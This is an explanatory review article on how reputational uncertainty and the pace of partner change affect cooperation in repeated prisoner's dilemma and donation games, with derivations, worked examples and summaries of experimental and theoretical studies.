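# Reputational uncertainty, the pace of social change, and cooperation in repeated interactions

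## The prisoner's dilemma, reputation and the choice of partners

In game theory and the behavioural sciences, to cooperate is to give something up so that someone else gains more than you lose. People who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by rewarding those who cooperate and punishing those who do not. The simplest theory assumes that each person sees exactly what the other did, and that the same two people keep dealing with each other. In practice, a parcel can go missing through no fault of the seller, a rumour can be wrong, and people can change partners. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied how these complications affect cooperation, using two concepts. Reputational uncertainty is doubt about whether a person's record shows what that person did or meant to do. The pace of social change is how quickly a person's set of partners changes.

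### A single meeting

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gives the game its name, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

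Biologists and economists often use a stripped-down version, the donation game. Two players choose at the same moment. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, with b larger than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, your payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 (b − c) | −1 (−c) |
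| **You defect** | 3 (b) | 0 |

In either column, defecting earns you exactly 1 point more than cooperating, because you save the cost. Defecting is therefore better for you whatever the other player does, and the same is true for them. Two people who care only about their own points will both defect and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

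Ordinary trade has the same structure. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Bill and Rose each own a cap and prefer the other's. Each would do best by keeping their own cap and also getting the other's. If both value the other's cap at three times their own, each payoff is one point higher than in the table.

### Meeting again

Suppose now that after every round the same two people play another with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability. In early comments on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash distinguished games with a known last round from games that might always go on. With a known last round, cooperation unravels. Both players defect in the final round because it is a single meeting. Defecting in the round before then has no later consequences, so both defect there too, and so on back to the start. When there is no known last round, a player who defects always risks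 losing the other's future cooperation.

Nash also described the harshest way to use that fact, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim, or permanent retaliation. We can find out when it can sustain cooperation by comparing two courses of action for a player whose partner uses it.

If you always cooperate, you earn b − c in every round. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so you expect (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If you defect now, you earn b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

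(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

Waiting to defect does not help, since the chance of continuing never changes and the comparison between cooperating and defecting is therefore the same in every round. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once both players have turned to it, neither gains by cooperating alone.

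With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At δ = 1/2, steady cooperation is worth 4 points and defection 3. At δ = 1/5, cooperation is worth 2.5 points, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation. In the donation game, g is c/(b − c), and the formula reduces to c/b.

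A continuation probability above c/b makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both players always defecting is also an equilibrium at any continuation probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled choices by 2,415 participants in 15 papers, and one of the cases they estimate is the game in the table, after rescaling. They estimate that people playing their fifteenth repeated game cooperate in the first round about 20% of the time when δ is 0.105, 50% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.895. For people playing their first repeated game, the estimates range only from 49% to 62%, so much of the response to δ comes with experience.

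Half of the experienced players still defect at δ = 0.5, well above the threshold of one third. Caution explains some of this. A cooperator who meets a committed defector loses a point, and the c/b condition ignores that risk because it assumes the partner will cooperate. If a player thinks a partner is equally likely to play permanent retaliation or always defect, cooperation is worthwhile only when δ is at least 1/2. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where it could withstand considerable doubt about the partner's strategy. Players can have this doubt about what a partner will do next even when everyone sees the past perfectly.

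### Three ways to answer good and bad conduct

Permanent retaliation is an extreme case of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. Tit-for-tat is a milder case, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Direct reciprocity requires no information beyond a player's own experience, but the same pair must meet again.

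Indirect reciprocity is treating a person according to how they treated others. It depends on reputation, which is what others know about a person's past actions, and it can work between people who will never meet twice if news of those actions spreads. Nowak and Sigmund modelled reputation as an "image score" that rises by one point when someone helps and falls by one when they refuse. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which Wedekind and Milinski tested the idea on Swiss students. In eight groups of ten, a student could give up 2 francs so that another received 4, knowing the other's earlier choices and that the other could not return the favour directly. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports that the students took image scores into account. Image scoring is only one way to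 judge reputation. A community also has to decide whether refusing to help a known cheat should harm a person's reputation, and different answers produce different amounts of cooperation.

Partner choice means starting, keeping or ending a relationship based on how the other party behaves. The sanction is the loss of the relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the effect with an optional prisoner's dilemma, in which either player can opt out and both then receive a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in this game, because opting out is a better reply to a defector than defecting.

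Direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and partner choice overlap in practice. Someone who leaves a partner after being cheated is using partner choice to practise direct reciprocity, and someone who refuses a newcomer with a bad reputation is combining partner choice with indirect reciprocity. The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) shows that when players can leave and find someone else, partners lose some of their power to discipline each other. The derivation above assumed that a cheat could not escape retaliation in this way.

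### One action for many neighbours

Much of the research puts people in a network, where a link joins two players who play the game with each other in that round. A player's neighbours are the people they are linked to. In most of these studies each player picks a single action that applies to every neighbour, and this rule makes a large difference to the results.

Suppose a player has four neighbours, three who cooperate and one who defects, again with b = 3 and c = 1. If the player could treat each neighbour separately, the sensible reply would be to defect on the defector and cooperate with the other three, earning 6 points without harming them. If the player must choose one action for all four, cooperating earns 5 points and lets the defector keep profiting. Defecting earns 9 points in that round but deprives each cooperator of 3 points and gives them a defection to respond to. If the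 player can cut the link to the defector, cooperating with the remaining three again earns 6 points without harming them.

*Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes action punishment, which is answering defection with defection, from network punishment, which is cutting a link or refusing to form one. Action punishment works well between two people but badly in a network where each player must take the same action toward every partner, because it also harms partners who did not defect. The researchers still keep this single-action rule because without it a network is only a collection of independent pairs.

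Fixed networks do little by themselves to help people cooperate. In some models where players imitate successful neighbours, clusters of cooperators can survive if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours each player has. With b = 3 and c = 1, that allows at most two neighbours. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews early experiments on a grid of 169 people with eight neighbours each and a grid of 625 people with four each. Cooperation in both fell to about the level expected if everyone had played with everyone. The paper also presents a model in which cooperators can refuse to play with a defecting neighbour, deciding separately for each one. Cooperation can take over in that model if the return on cooperating is high enough for the number of neighbours.

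In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, Wardil and Hauert (2016) made the link itself the cooperative act. Each round, participants paid one token for every person they chose to give two tokens to, and they could add or drop up to two recipients. By the end they were giving to 62% of the others when they could not see who gave to them and 69% when they could, a difference that could be due to chance. Being able to repay givers directly therefore added little to total giving, even though participants could choose how to treat each person separately.

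People don't always keep their dealings with different partners separate, and someone cheated by one partner may be curt with the next. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models this spillover between a player's simultaneous games. In the model, spillover makes cooperation harder to maintain and increases the forgiveness it requires, especially in densely connected groups.

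### Why a record may mislead

Reputational uncertainty has three sources, which call for different responses.

One source of uncertainty is error. A person may try to cooperate and fail, or may cooperate and have an observer mistake it for defection. In the usual laboratory version, which Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2012) used with pairs in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, the computer switches an intended action to its opposite with a known probability, and the partner sees only the resulting action. When the switch turns cooperation into defection, the partner loses the benefit, whereas a misreport harms only the reputation of the person it concerns.

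Reputations can also be uncertain because information is missing, either because nobody observed the past interactions, because the record covers only a few rounds, or because checking it takes money or effort. A blank record may belong to an honest newcomer or to a cheat who has just arrived from elsewhere.

People also falsify reputational information by buying good ratings or spreading lies about rivals. Takács and colleagues distinguish these strategic lies from the random errors that enter gossip as it spreads. When errors are random, a single bad mark means little, and waiting for a longer record helps to average them out. A longer record doesn't protect against deliberate falsification, because a dishonest person can fabricate as much of it as needed. Checking several independent sources offers better protection.

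### What "fast" means

The pace of change has several meanings too, and writers do not always say which they intend.

In laboratory experiments, the pace of social change most often means how often people can revise their links. The usual measure is the updating rate, the share of pairs who get the chance to make or cut a link in a round. When the computer draws pairs at random, a particular pair gets a chance every two rounds on average at an updating rate of 50%, and every ten rounds at 10%.

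The pace of social change can also mean how quickly pairs break up. This sense is the closest to δ in the derivation above, and a faster pace shortens the future that keeps a pair together.

In a third sense, the pace of social change is how quickly the population turns over, as when people move into and out of a town or a trading site. Turnover affects reputation because newcomers bring no local record and leavers escape theirs. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) discusses online platforms where a user can quit and rejoin under a new name, so a cheat can never do worse than a new entrant. Friedman and Resnick showed that if players also make occasional mistakes, this caps what the community can earn, however patient its members are. One remedy is to give all newcomers, including honest ones, poor terms for a while.

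A group can change quickly in one of these senses and slowly in another. If anyone may drop any partner in every round, the updating rate is high, but contented cooperators may stay together to the end. If an experimenter instead assigns new partners each round, pairs last a single round and nobody chooses their partner. Most experiments on the pace of change vary the updating rate and keep the group's membership fixed, so they are evidence about the freedom to revise one's relationships, but only weak evidence about places where people keep arriving and leaving.

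### Why theory leaves the direction open

Doubt about reputations could lower cooperation. A cheat can pass off a deliberate defection as an accident, and punishing a real accident can ruin a good relationship. But doubt can also raise cooperation. If people allow for bad luck, one bad round need not start a chain of retaliation. And someone with a poor record still has a reason to behave well if others don't treat that record as final, but may have none if their bad reputation is certain and permanent.

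Faster social change can also either help or hurt cooperation. When people can revise their links often, the threat of leaving is credible, and cooperators can find one another and shut out defectors. But defectors can also take the benefit and move on before anyone retaliates, and people have less reason to invest in a partner they could easily replace.

In the model presented in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, partner choice usually raises the amount of help people give when others can see it. It lowers the amount they give unseen, because someone who can easily switch partners has less at stake in the current partner's welfare and may leave just when that partner most needs help. Whether the freedom to change partners does good therefore depends partly on how much others can observe, and an experiment that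 varies only one of these factors may get a result that holds only for its setting of the other. Gallo and colleagues crossed the two factors in a single experiment for this kind of reason, but most of the evidence comes from studies of one at a time.

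## Theory: cooperation when reputations are uncertain

Two people who both want to cooperate can still end up punishing each other if their actions sometimes come out wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and both use tit-for-tat. They cooperate until round 4, when an error turns Ann's cooperation into defection:

| Round | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates |
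| 4 | defects by accident | cooperates |
| 5 | cooperates | defects |
| 6 | defects | cooperates |
| 7 | cooperates | defects |

In round 5 Ben copies Ann's accidental defection while Ann copies his cooperation, and they take turns retaliating until another error occurs. Each gains 3 points in one round and loses 1 in the next, an average of 1, where steady cooperation would earn them 2. An error that turns a defection into cooperation gets both cooperating again, while one that turns cooperation into a defection leaves both defecting until a further error. Over a long relationship the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so each player cooperates only half the time. This holds however rare errors are, because when errors are rarer, the pair also waits longer for one that restores cooperation.

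Permanent retaliation does worse still. If each action has a 15% chance of being reversed, at least one of two players who both intend to cooperate will defect by accident in about 28% of rounds (1 − 0.85²). The first accident comes after fewer than four rounds on average, and it ends cooperation for good.

Ben would have done better to let Ann's defection pass. With a continuation probability δ of 7/8, so that the game lasts eight rounds on average, the alternating pattern earns him about 9 points from round 5 on, while unbroken cooperation earns him 16. Letting the defection pass earns Ben more whenever δ is above c/b. But the threat of retaliation also gives Ann a reason to cooperate only when δ is above c/b, so it can deter her only when Ben would do better not to carry it out. Dreber and colleagues note that tit-for-tat is typically not subgame-perfect for this reason, meaning that following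 it is not always in a player's interest after a defection.

### The price of leniency

Players can repair errors through leniency (not retaliating at the first defection) or forgiveness (returning to cooperation after punishing). Both also reduce the penalty for deliberate defection.

Tit-for-two-tats is a lenient strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single error does no lasting harm. However, a partner who knows the rule can defect every second round, earn 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, and never face retaliation.

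Win-stay, lose-shift is a forgiving strategy. A player who uses it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After Ann's accident, both would defect once and then cooperate again. Because the punishment lasts only one round, even without errors it deters deliberate defection only if δ is at least c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in this example. Against someone who always defects, a player using this strategy cooperates every second round. Dreber and colleagues calculated that with an error rate of 1/8 and δ = 7/8, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when b/c is 4 but not when it is 2 or 2.5.

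We can work out how lenient a player can be without undermining cooperation. Suppose Ben always cooperates after seeing Ann cooperate, and retaliates with probability r after seeing her defect. Each action is reversed with probability ε.

- If Ann means to defect instead of cooperating, the chance that she actually cooperates falls from 1 − ε to ε. She saves (1 − 2ε)c on average.
- Ben becomes more likely to see a defection, by the same margin of 1 − 2ε. He then means to retaliate with probability r, and his own action may also go wrong. Ann's expected loss in the next round is δ(1 − 2ε)²rb.

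Cooperating is at least as good for Ann when the loss is no smaller than the saving, which gives

r ≥ c / (δ(1 − 2ε)b).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 7/8, Ben must retaliate against at least 38% of defections if there are no errors, and at least 54% if the error rate is 15%. Errors make leniency more useful but also reduce how much of it is safe. At the 15% error rate, two players who both retaliate against 54% of defections cooperate in about 76% of rounds over a long relationship. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 50% of rounds, and even two unconditional cooperators cooperate in only 85% because of the errors.

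Always retaliating (r = 1) gives the lowest δ at which this kind of strategy can support cooperation, (c/b)/(1 − 2ε). The lowest b/c in the games that Dreber and colleagues studied was 1.5. With their error rate of 1/8, the threshold in that game was 8/9, compared with 2/3 without errors. Their δ was 7/8, just below the threshold, and always defecting was the only equilibrium.

Both players are willing to follow the strategy only if r is exactly at the minimum, where each is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If Ben retaliates more often than that, Ann strictly prefers to cooperate in every round, including the rounds when she is supposed to retaliate against him.

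### What patience can achieve

Other strategies can sustain cooperation under noise without striking this balance. Edward Green and Robert Porter gave an early example in 1984 with a cartel whose members see only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly sold too much or that demand was weak. The firms respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war, then return to collusion. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows weak demand, but the firms still have to fight them because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

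Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a much more general result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, assuming that all players see the same noisy outcome. If players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than they could secure alone can arise in equilibrium, including those from near-complete cooperation. The main condition is that no two deviations by different players lead to the same pattern of outcomes. Players who can tell who probably deviated can punish that person by shifting gains to the others, but otherwise they can only punish by destroying value for everyone, as the cartel does.

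The noisy prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because each player's action is visible separately. But the theorem applies to very patient players, and Dreber and colleagues point out that no general result describes every equilibrium at a given δ. Always defecting is an equilibrium with or without noise. Experiments are needed to learn how people play, and in the laboratory noise makes them markedly more lenient.

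### What one defection proves, and what five rounds prove

So far, players have reacted to single actions. A player who can see several of another player's past actions can do better by inferring what kind of person that player is.

Suppose the error rate is 15% and a record shows someone's last five actions as others saw them. If that person always means to cooperate, the number of cooperative acts in the record follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly four, for example, is 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15, or 39%. The record shows four or five cooperative acts about 84% of the time, two or three about 16%, and none or one about 0.2%. If the person always means to defect, it shows none or one about 84% of the time, two or three about 16%, and four or five about 0.2%.

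Bayes' rule updates the odds that someone is a defector by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is if they are a defector than if they are not. A constant defector shows a defection 85% of the time and an intended cooperator 15% of the time, so a single observed defection multiplies the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7. If half of the population are defectors, the probability that the person is one rises from 50% to 85%. If only one person in ten is a defector, it rises from 10% to just 39%, so the person is still more likely to be an intended cooperator.

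Each cooperative act divides the odds by the same 5.7, so one cooperation cancels one defection and their order does not matter. The table shows the results for a whole record.

| Cooperative acts in five rounds | Chance if the person always means to cooperate | Chance if the person always means to defect | Probability of a defector, if half are | Probability of a defector, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
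| 5 | 44% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 4 | 39% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.4% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 14% | 85% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 39% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 44% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

A record of two cooperative acts and three defections is as strong a sign of a constant defector as a single defection, because the two cooperative acts cancel out two of the defections. A player with at most one cooperative act out of five is almost certainly a constant defector, even if defectors are rare. Shunning only players with such records wrongly excludes about one in 450 of those who intend to cooperate, but misses about one in six constant defectors. Shunning everyone with fewer than three cooperative acts makes both error rates 2.7%, compared with 15% when judging by one round alone.

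### Hiding among the errors

Few cheats would defect every time. Someone might instead mean to cooperate in four rounds out of every five and defect on purpose in the other. This person's record would show four or five cooperative acts 58% of the time, two or three 41% of the time, and none or one only 1% of the time. If half of the population behaves like this and the other half always means to cooperate, a record with four or five cooperative acts lowers the probability that the person is an occasional defector only from 50% to 41%.

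Longer records help distinguish occasional defectors from honest players, but only slowly. Occasional defectors appear to defect in 29% of rounds and honest players in 15%, so telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 70 rounds. Identifying a constant defector takes five. At δ = 7/8, an average game ends long before round 70.

A good record also protects a player who wants to exploit it. If an observer starts out thinking that half of the population are constant defectors, and then sees someone cooperate in four rounds out of five, the odds are 182 to 1 that this person is a cooperator. One more defection lowers them to 32 to 1, which is still 97%. Opportunistic play, which is defecting on purpose after building a good record, therefore brings little penalty at first if observers look only for constant defectors. Observers can deter it by punishing players whose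 records an honest player would quite often produce by accident, but then some honest players are punished too.

### News about strangers

Indirect reciprocity between strangers depends on information about reputations, and Nowak and Sigmund derived a simple condition for how much is needed. Let q be the probability that someone knows the reputation of the person they could help, and suppose everyone helps unless they know that the other person refuses to help people.

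A person who helps pays c and receives b. A person who never helps pays nothing, and receives b only from those who have not heard, which happens with probability 1 − q. Helping is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, people must know each other's reputations more than a third of the time. In a repeated game, δ, the chance of meeting again, must exceed the same threshold. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* likens the condition to Hamilton's rule, in which relatives help each other if their degree of kinship exceeds c/b. It also describes a model in which reputation and help vary by degrees, and missing information mainly changes how quickly reputations settle. How much q matters therefore depends on how people form and use their judgements.

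The derivation also assumes that people can refuse to help a cheat without losing their own good standing. Under image scoring, any refusal lowers a person's score, so people may help cheats to protect their own scores, and the cheats go unpunished. A community can avoid this by considering whom a person refused. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all the rules of this kind that label each person good or bad, and found eight that sustain cooperation. Takács and colleagues list what these "leading eight" have in common. A good person stays good by helping good people, and anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. Good people can refuse to help bad people without losing their standing, and a bad person can recover by helping a good one.

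### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority assigning reputations that the whole population adopts. An error can give someone the wrong reputation under such a system, but everyone still agrees on it.

Disagreements about reputations are harder to stop from spreading. Under "stern judging", one of the eight rules, you earn a good reputation by helping good people and refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing anything else. Suppose Ann misreads what Ben did and thinks he is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. When Cara helps Ben, the others approve, but Ann sees her help a bad person and decides that she is bad too. Ann later refuses to help Cara, and the others decide that Ann is bad because they saw her refuse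 a good person. Ann's mistake about Ben has now led to disagreements about both Cara and Ann.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated all eight rules with private opinions. Observers saw 90% of interactions and misperceived 5% of those they saw. People who used stern judging formed opinions of others that were no better than random. People who used a related rule called "judging" came to think everyone was bad.

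The researchers then let simulated players switch to strategies that were earning more. Each rule competed with unconditional helpers and constant defectors in a population of 50 with b/c = 5.

- Four of the rules, including stern judging, all but disappeared and were in use less than 1% of the time. Under these rules, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good. Constant defectors could therefore gain good reputations just by refusing each other, and in a mixed population the rules' followers rated 31% to 50% of them as good.
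- Judging was in use half of the time, but its followers never helped anyone.
- Two rules were in use 24% and 30% of the time. Unconditional helpers displaced their followers, and defectors then exploited the helpers.
- Only "consistent standing" dominated, at 89%. It resembles stern judging, except that a bad person who meets another bad person is supposed to help.

Even with consistent standing, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. A population that uses the rule always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulate. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values of b/c, because unconditional helpers can displace people who use a rule when helping becomes very productive.

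These simulated people never talk to each other, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that gossip and discussion could bring their opinions back into agreement. More finely graded reputations may also help. In 2023 Schmid, Ekbatani, Hilbe and Chatterjee showed that numerical scores can stabilise indirect reciprocity under imperfect information. With such scores, a single misread act shifts a reputation by one step instead of reversing it.

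*Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) distinguishes misperceiving an action from seeing it correctly but misremembering the verdict. Unconditional cooperators think well of everyone, so only the second error affects them. Among people who follow the leading eight and mostly think well of each other, the two errors have similar effects, because their verdicts depend mainly on the action they saw.

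People can also fall back on their own experience. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it.

### What a simple record can support

A community may lack the information that the leading eight require. On eBay, for example, a buyer can look up how a seller treated past customers but not how those customers behaved. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, asked how much cooperation such records can support when people meet at random and no two expect to meet again.

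In the donation game, no strict equilibrium supports cooperation if records show only each person's own actions. A strict equilibrium is one where everyone strictly prefers to do what the equilibrium prescribes. Defecting saves you c whatever your partner does. The harm to your record is also the same whatever your partner does, because the record leaves out the partner's action. So if defecting is better for you against a cheat, it must also be better against a cooperator. Nobody can strictly prefer to defect on cheats and cooperate with everyone else, so cheats go unpunished and everyone defects.

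The problem goes away if the record also shows what each partner did, because observers can then excuse a defection that responded to another defection. Clark and colleagues show that such records can support almost complete cooperation when people stay in the community for a long time and errors are rare. A person who breaks the rules falls into bad standing and regains good standing after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection.

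Records of a person's own actions can still be enough to sustain cooperation in games where defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator. This requires that the temptation to cheat be small enough or the difference in gains large enough. Such records are also enough when players can leave their partners. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a cooperator, so observers do not need to know whether a departure was justified. This is a theoretical reason to expect that partner choice can work with poorer information than retaliation needs.

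Two other results show that cooperation is possible when the assumptions behind the negative result are relaxed. *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi 2010) shows this for players who can see a partner's past actions and nothing else. The players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as Ann and Ben were when r was exactly at the threshold, so they are willing to treat cooperators and defectors differently. Heller and Mohlin (2018) found a similar result for completely patient players who see only a sample of a partner's past actions, in a community where a few people always defect.

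However, Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a record costs anything, since it relies on players being indifferent and an indifferent player has no reason to pay for information. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players send each other messages.

These models all assume that errors are rare, or at least not too damaging. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) measures the harm done by larger amounts of noise. In its model, a joint project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise. Each person's record lists past successes and failures, but a failure does not show who was at fault. If matched partners never settle for an outcome when another is better for both, people do best by turning a cooperator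 into a permanent outcast with some fixed probability after a failure.

If one honest project in nine fails, the paper's formula caps average payoffs at 94% of those from full cooperation when b/c is 6, and at 87% when it is 4. As b/c falls towards 3 the cap drops to 56%, and below 3 no cooperation is possible. As noise increases, two people who only deal with each other lose less than members of a community, where outcasts also cause failures for the innocent people they meet, some of whom become outcasts themselves. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are comparatively good at supporting relationships where little is at stake, while fixed partnerships are better at supporting those where cheating is tempting.

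### Doubt that creates cooperation

Uncertainty about what a person did mostly makes cooperation harder, but uncertainty about what kind of person they are can make it possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a small doubt about what kind of player the other is can keep cooperation from unravelling in a game with a known last round.

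Suppose Ann is selfish, but Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that she always plays tit-for-tat. If she defects without provocation, Ben learns that she is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game. She therefore gains at most 3 points by defecting. If she acts like a tit-for-tat player instead, Ben has good reason to cooperate. He risks losing 1 point if she turns out to be selfish, but a real tit-for-tat player would give him 2 points in every remaining round. When enough rounds remain, Ann earns more by continuing to play tit-for-tat.

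With b = 3 and c = 1, their formula implies that Ann will certainly imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 52 rounds remain. In the equilibria that are best for the players, nobody defects until 53 rounds are left. A game of 100 rounds then begins with at least 47 rounds of cooperation, and a game of 1,000 rounds with at least 947. Kreps and colleagues note that these bounds are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

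Even slight doubt can be enough to sustain cooperation. Ben may know that Ann is selfish, but if she is not sure that he knows, she still has a reason to pretend otherwise, and he has a reason to play along. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

Whether doubt can sustain cooperation depends on what the players are unsure about, though. If they wonder only whether the other enjoys mutual cooperation, both must have this doubt, and even then some equilibria have no lasting cooperation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that, with the right slight doubt about payoffs, a long finite game can produce almost any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure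 alone. To predict cooperation from hidden types, one therefore needs to know which types people believe others might be.

Errors also limit how long such a reputation lasts. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player who meets a succession of short-lived ones, as a shop meets its customers. For example, a shop might earn 2 from a trusting customer if it makes an effort and 3 if it does not, while customers see only a sign of its effort that is wrong 15% of the time. If everyone knows that the shop is selfish, a patient shop can average at most about 1.79 per customer. If customers think there is even a small chance that the shop always makes an effort, a sufficiently patient shop can expect, when it opens, to average close to 2.

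That advantage is temporary. If customers were sure that even a selfish shop would make an effort today, they would blame a bad sign on chance, and the shop would have no reason to make the effort. So a selfish shop must sometimes shirk. One bad sign hardly changes a strong reputation, so each lapse does the shop little harm, but the lapses add up and customers almost certainly learn the truth eventually. If customers could observe effort perfectly, the reputation could last for ever, because a single lapse would expose the shop at once. The result also requires the shop's type to be permanent. If a shop can change hands without its customers knowing, they never become certain of its type, and reputation can keep its value.

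## Theory: cooperation when partners change quickly

Easy exit lets cooperators leave defectors, but it also lets defectors leave before anyone retaliates. Which effect is stronger depends on what new partners learn about a person's past behavior and on how hard it is to start a new relationship.

### What a defector escapes

Suppose two people play the donation game and only chance can end their relationship. The game continues after each round with probability δ. The pair also breaks up with probability s, and both players then meet strangers who know nothing about them. Everyone cooperates with a new partner and defects forever against a partner who has defected.

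A defector gains c at once and forgoes b − c in every later round with the same partner. That punishment carries on into the next round only if the game continues and the pair stays together, which happens with probability δ(1 − s). After a break-up, honest players and defectors have the same prospects. The product therefore takes the place of δ in the c/b condition:

δ(1 − s) ≥ c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 7/8, cooperation can survive as long as no more than 62% of pairs break up each round. If b is 1.5, the limit is 24%.

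If a complete record follows every player, the next partner can continue the punishment. The factor 1 − s then drops out, and break-ups do not help the defector at all. Real news travels less reliably. Suppose a new partner hears of an old defection with probability q, and that news which fails to reach one partner is lost for good. The condition becomes

δ(1 − s(1 − q)) ≥ c/b.

Even if everyone changes partner after every round (s = 1), cooperation can survive at δ = 7/8 and b = 3 when q is at least 38%. Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, is essentially the special case in which partners change every round and the game always continues. These results assume that defecting against a known cheat doesn't harm a person's reputation, which is also true under the leading eight rules.

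### Why new partners need a trial

Defectors do even better when they can choose when to end a partnership. Someone can defect in the first round, leave at once and do the same to the next stranger. If everyone else cooperates from the first meeting, this player earns b in every round while the others earn b − c. Patience does not prevent this, because the defector leaves before a partner can retaliate. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that no equilibrium exists in which everyone starts by cooperating.

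In their model, players without a partner enter a pool that pairs them at random. After each round either partner can end the relationship, and players also leave the game for good at a constant rate. Nobody knows what a new partner did before. Cooperation is still possible if every new pair begins with a trial of T rounds in which both defect. If either player departs from this, they separate. Otherwise they cooperate after the trial and separate if either later defects. Graser and colleagues point out that partners build trust during the trial by staying together, even though both are defecting.

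The trial works because a cheat has to go through it again. Let p be the chance that a pair which wants to stay together survives a round. Someone who defects just after the trial gains c, then spends T rounds earning nothing with a new partner. Staying honest would have earned b − c in each of those rounds, as long as the old pair survived. Cheating does not pay if

(b − c)(p + p² + … + p^T) ≥ c.

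The shortest trial that meets this condition, and the share of rounds that people then spend cooperating, are as follows.

| b/c | Chance that a pair survives a round | Shortest trial | Share of rounds with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7/8 | 1 round | 88% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 round | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 2 rounds | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7/8 | 3 rounds | 67% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 6 rounds | 12% |
| 1.5 | 60% | none works | 0% |

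Faster turnover makes cooperation harder because people need a longer trial and have less time to benefit from cooperating afterwards. When a pair's chance of surviving each round, p, is 70%, the pair lasts 3.3 rounds on average, so most pairs never finish a six-round trial. If p is below c/b, no trial is long enough to sustain cooperation.

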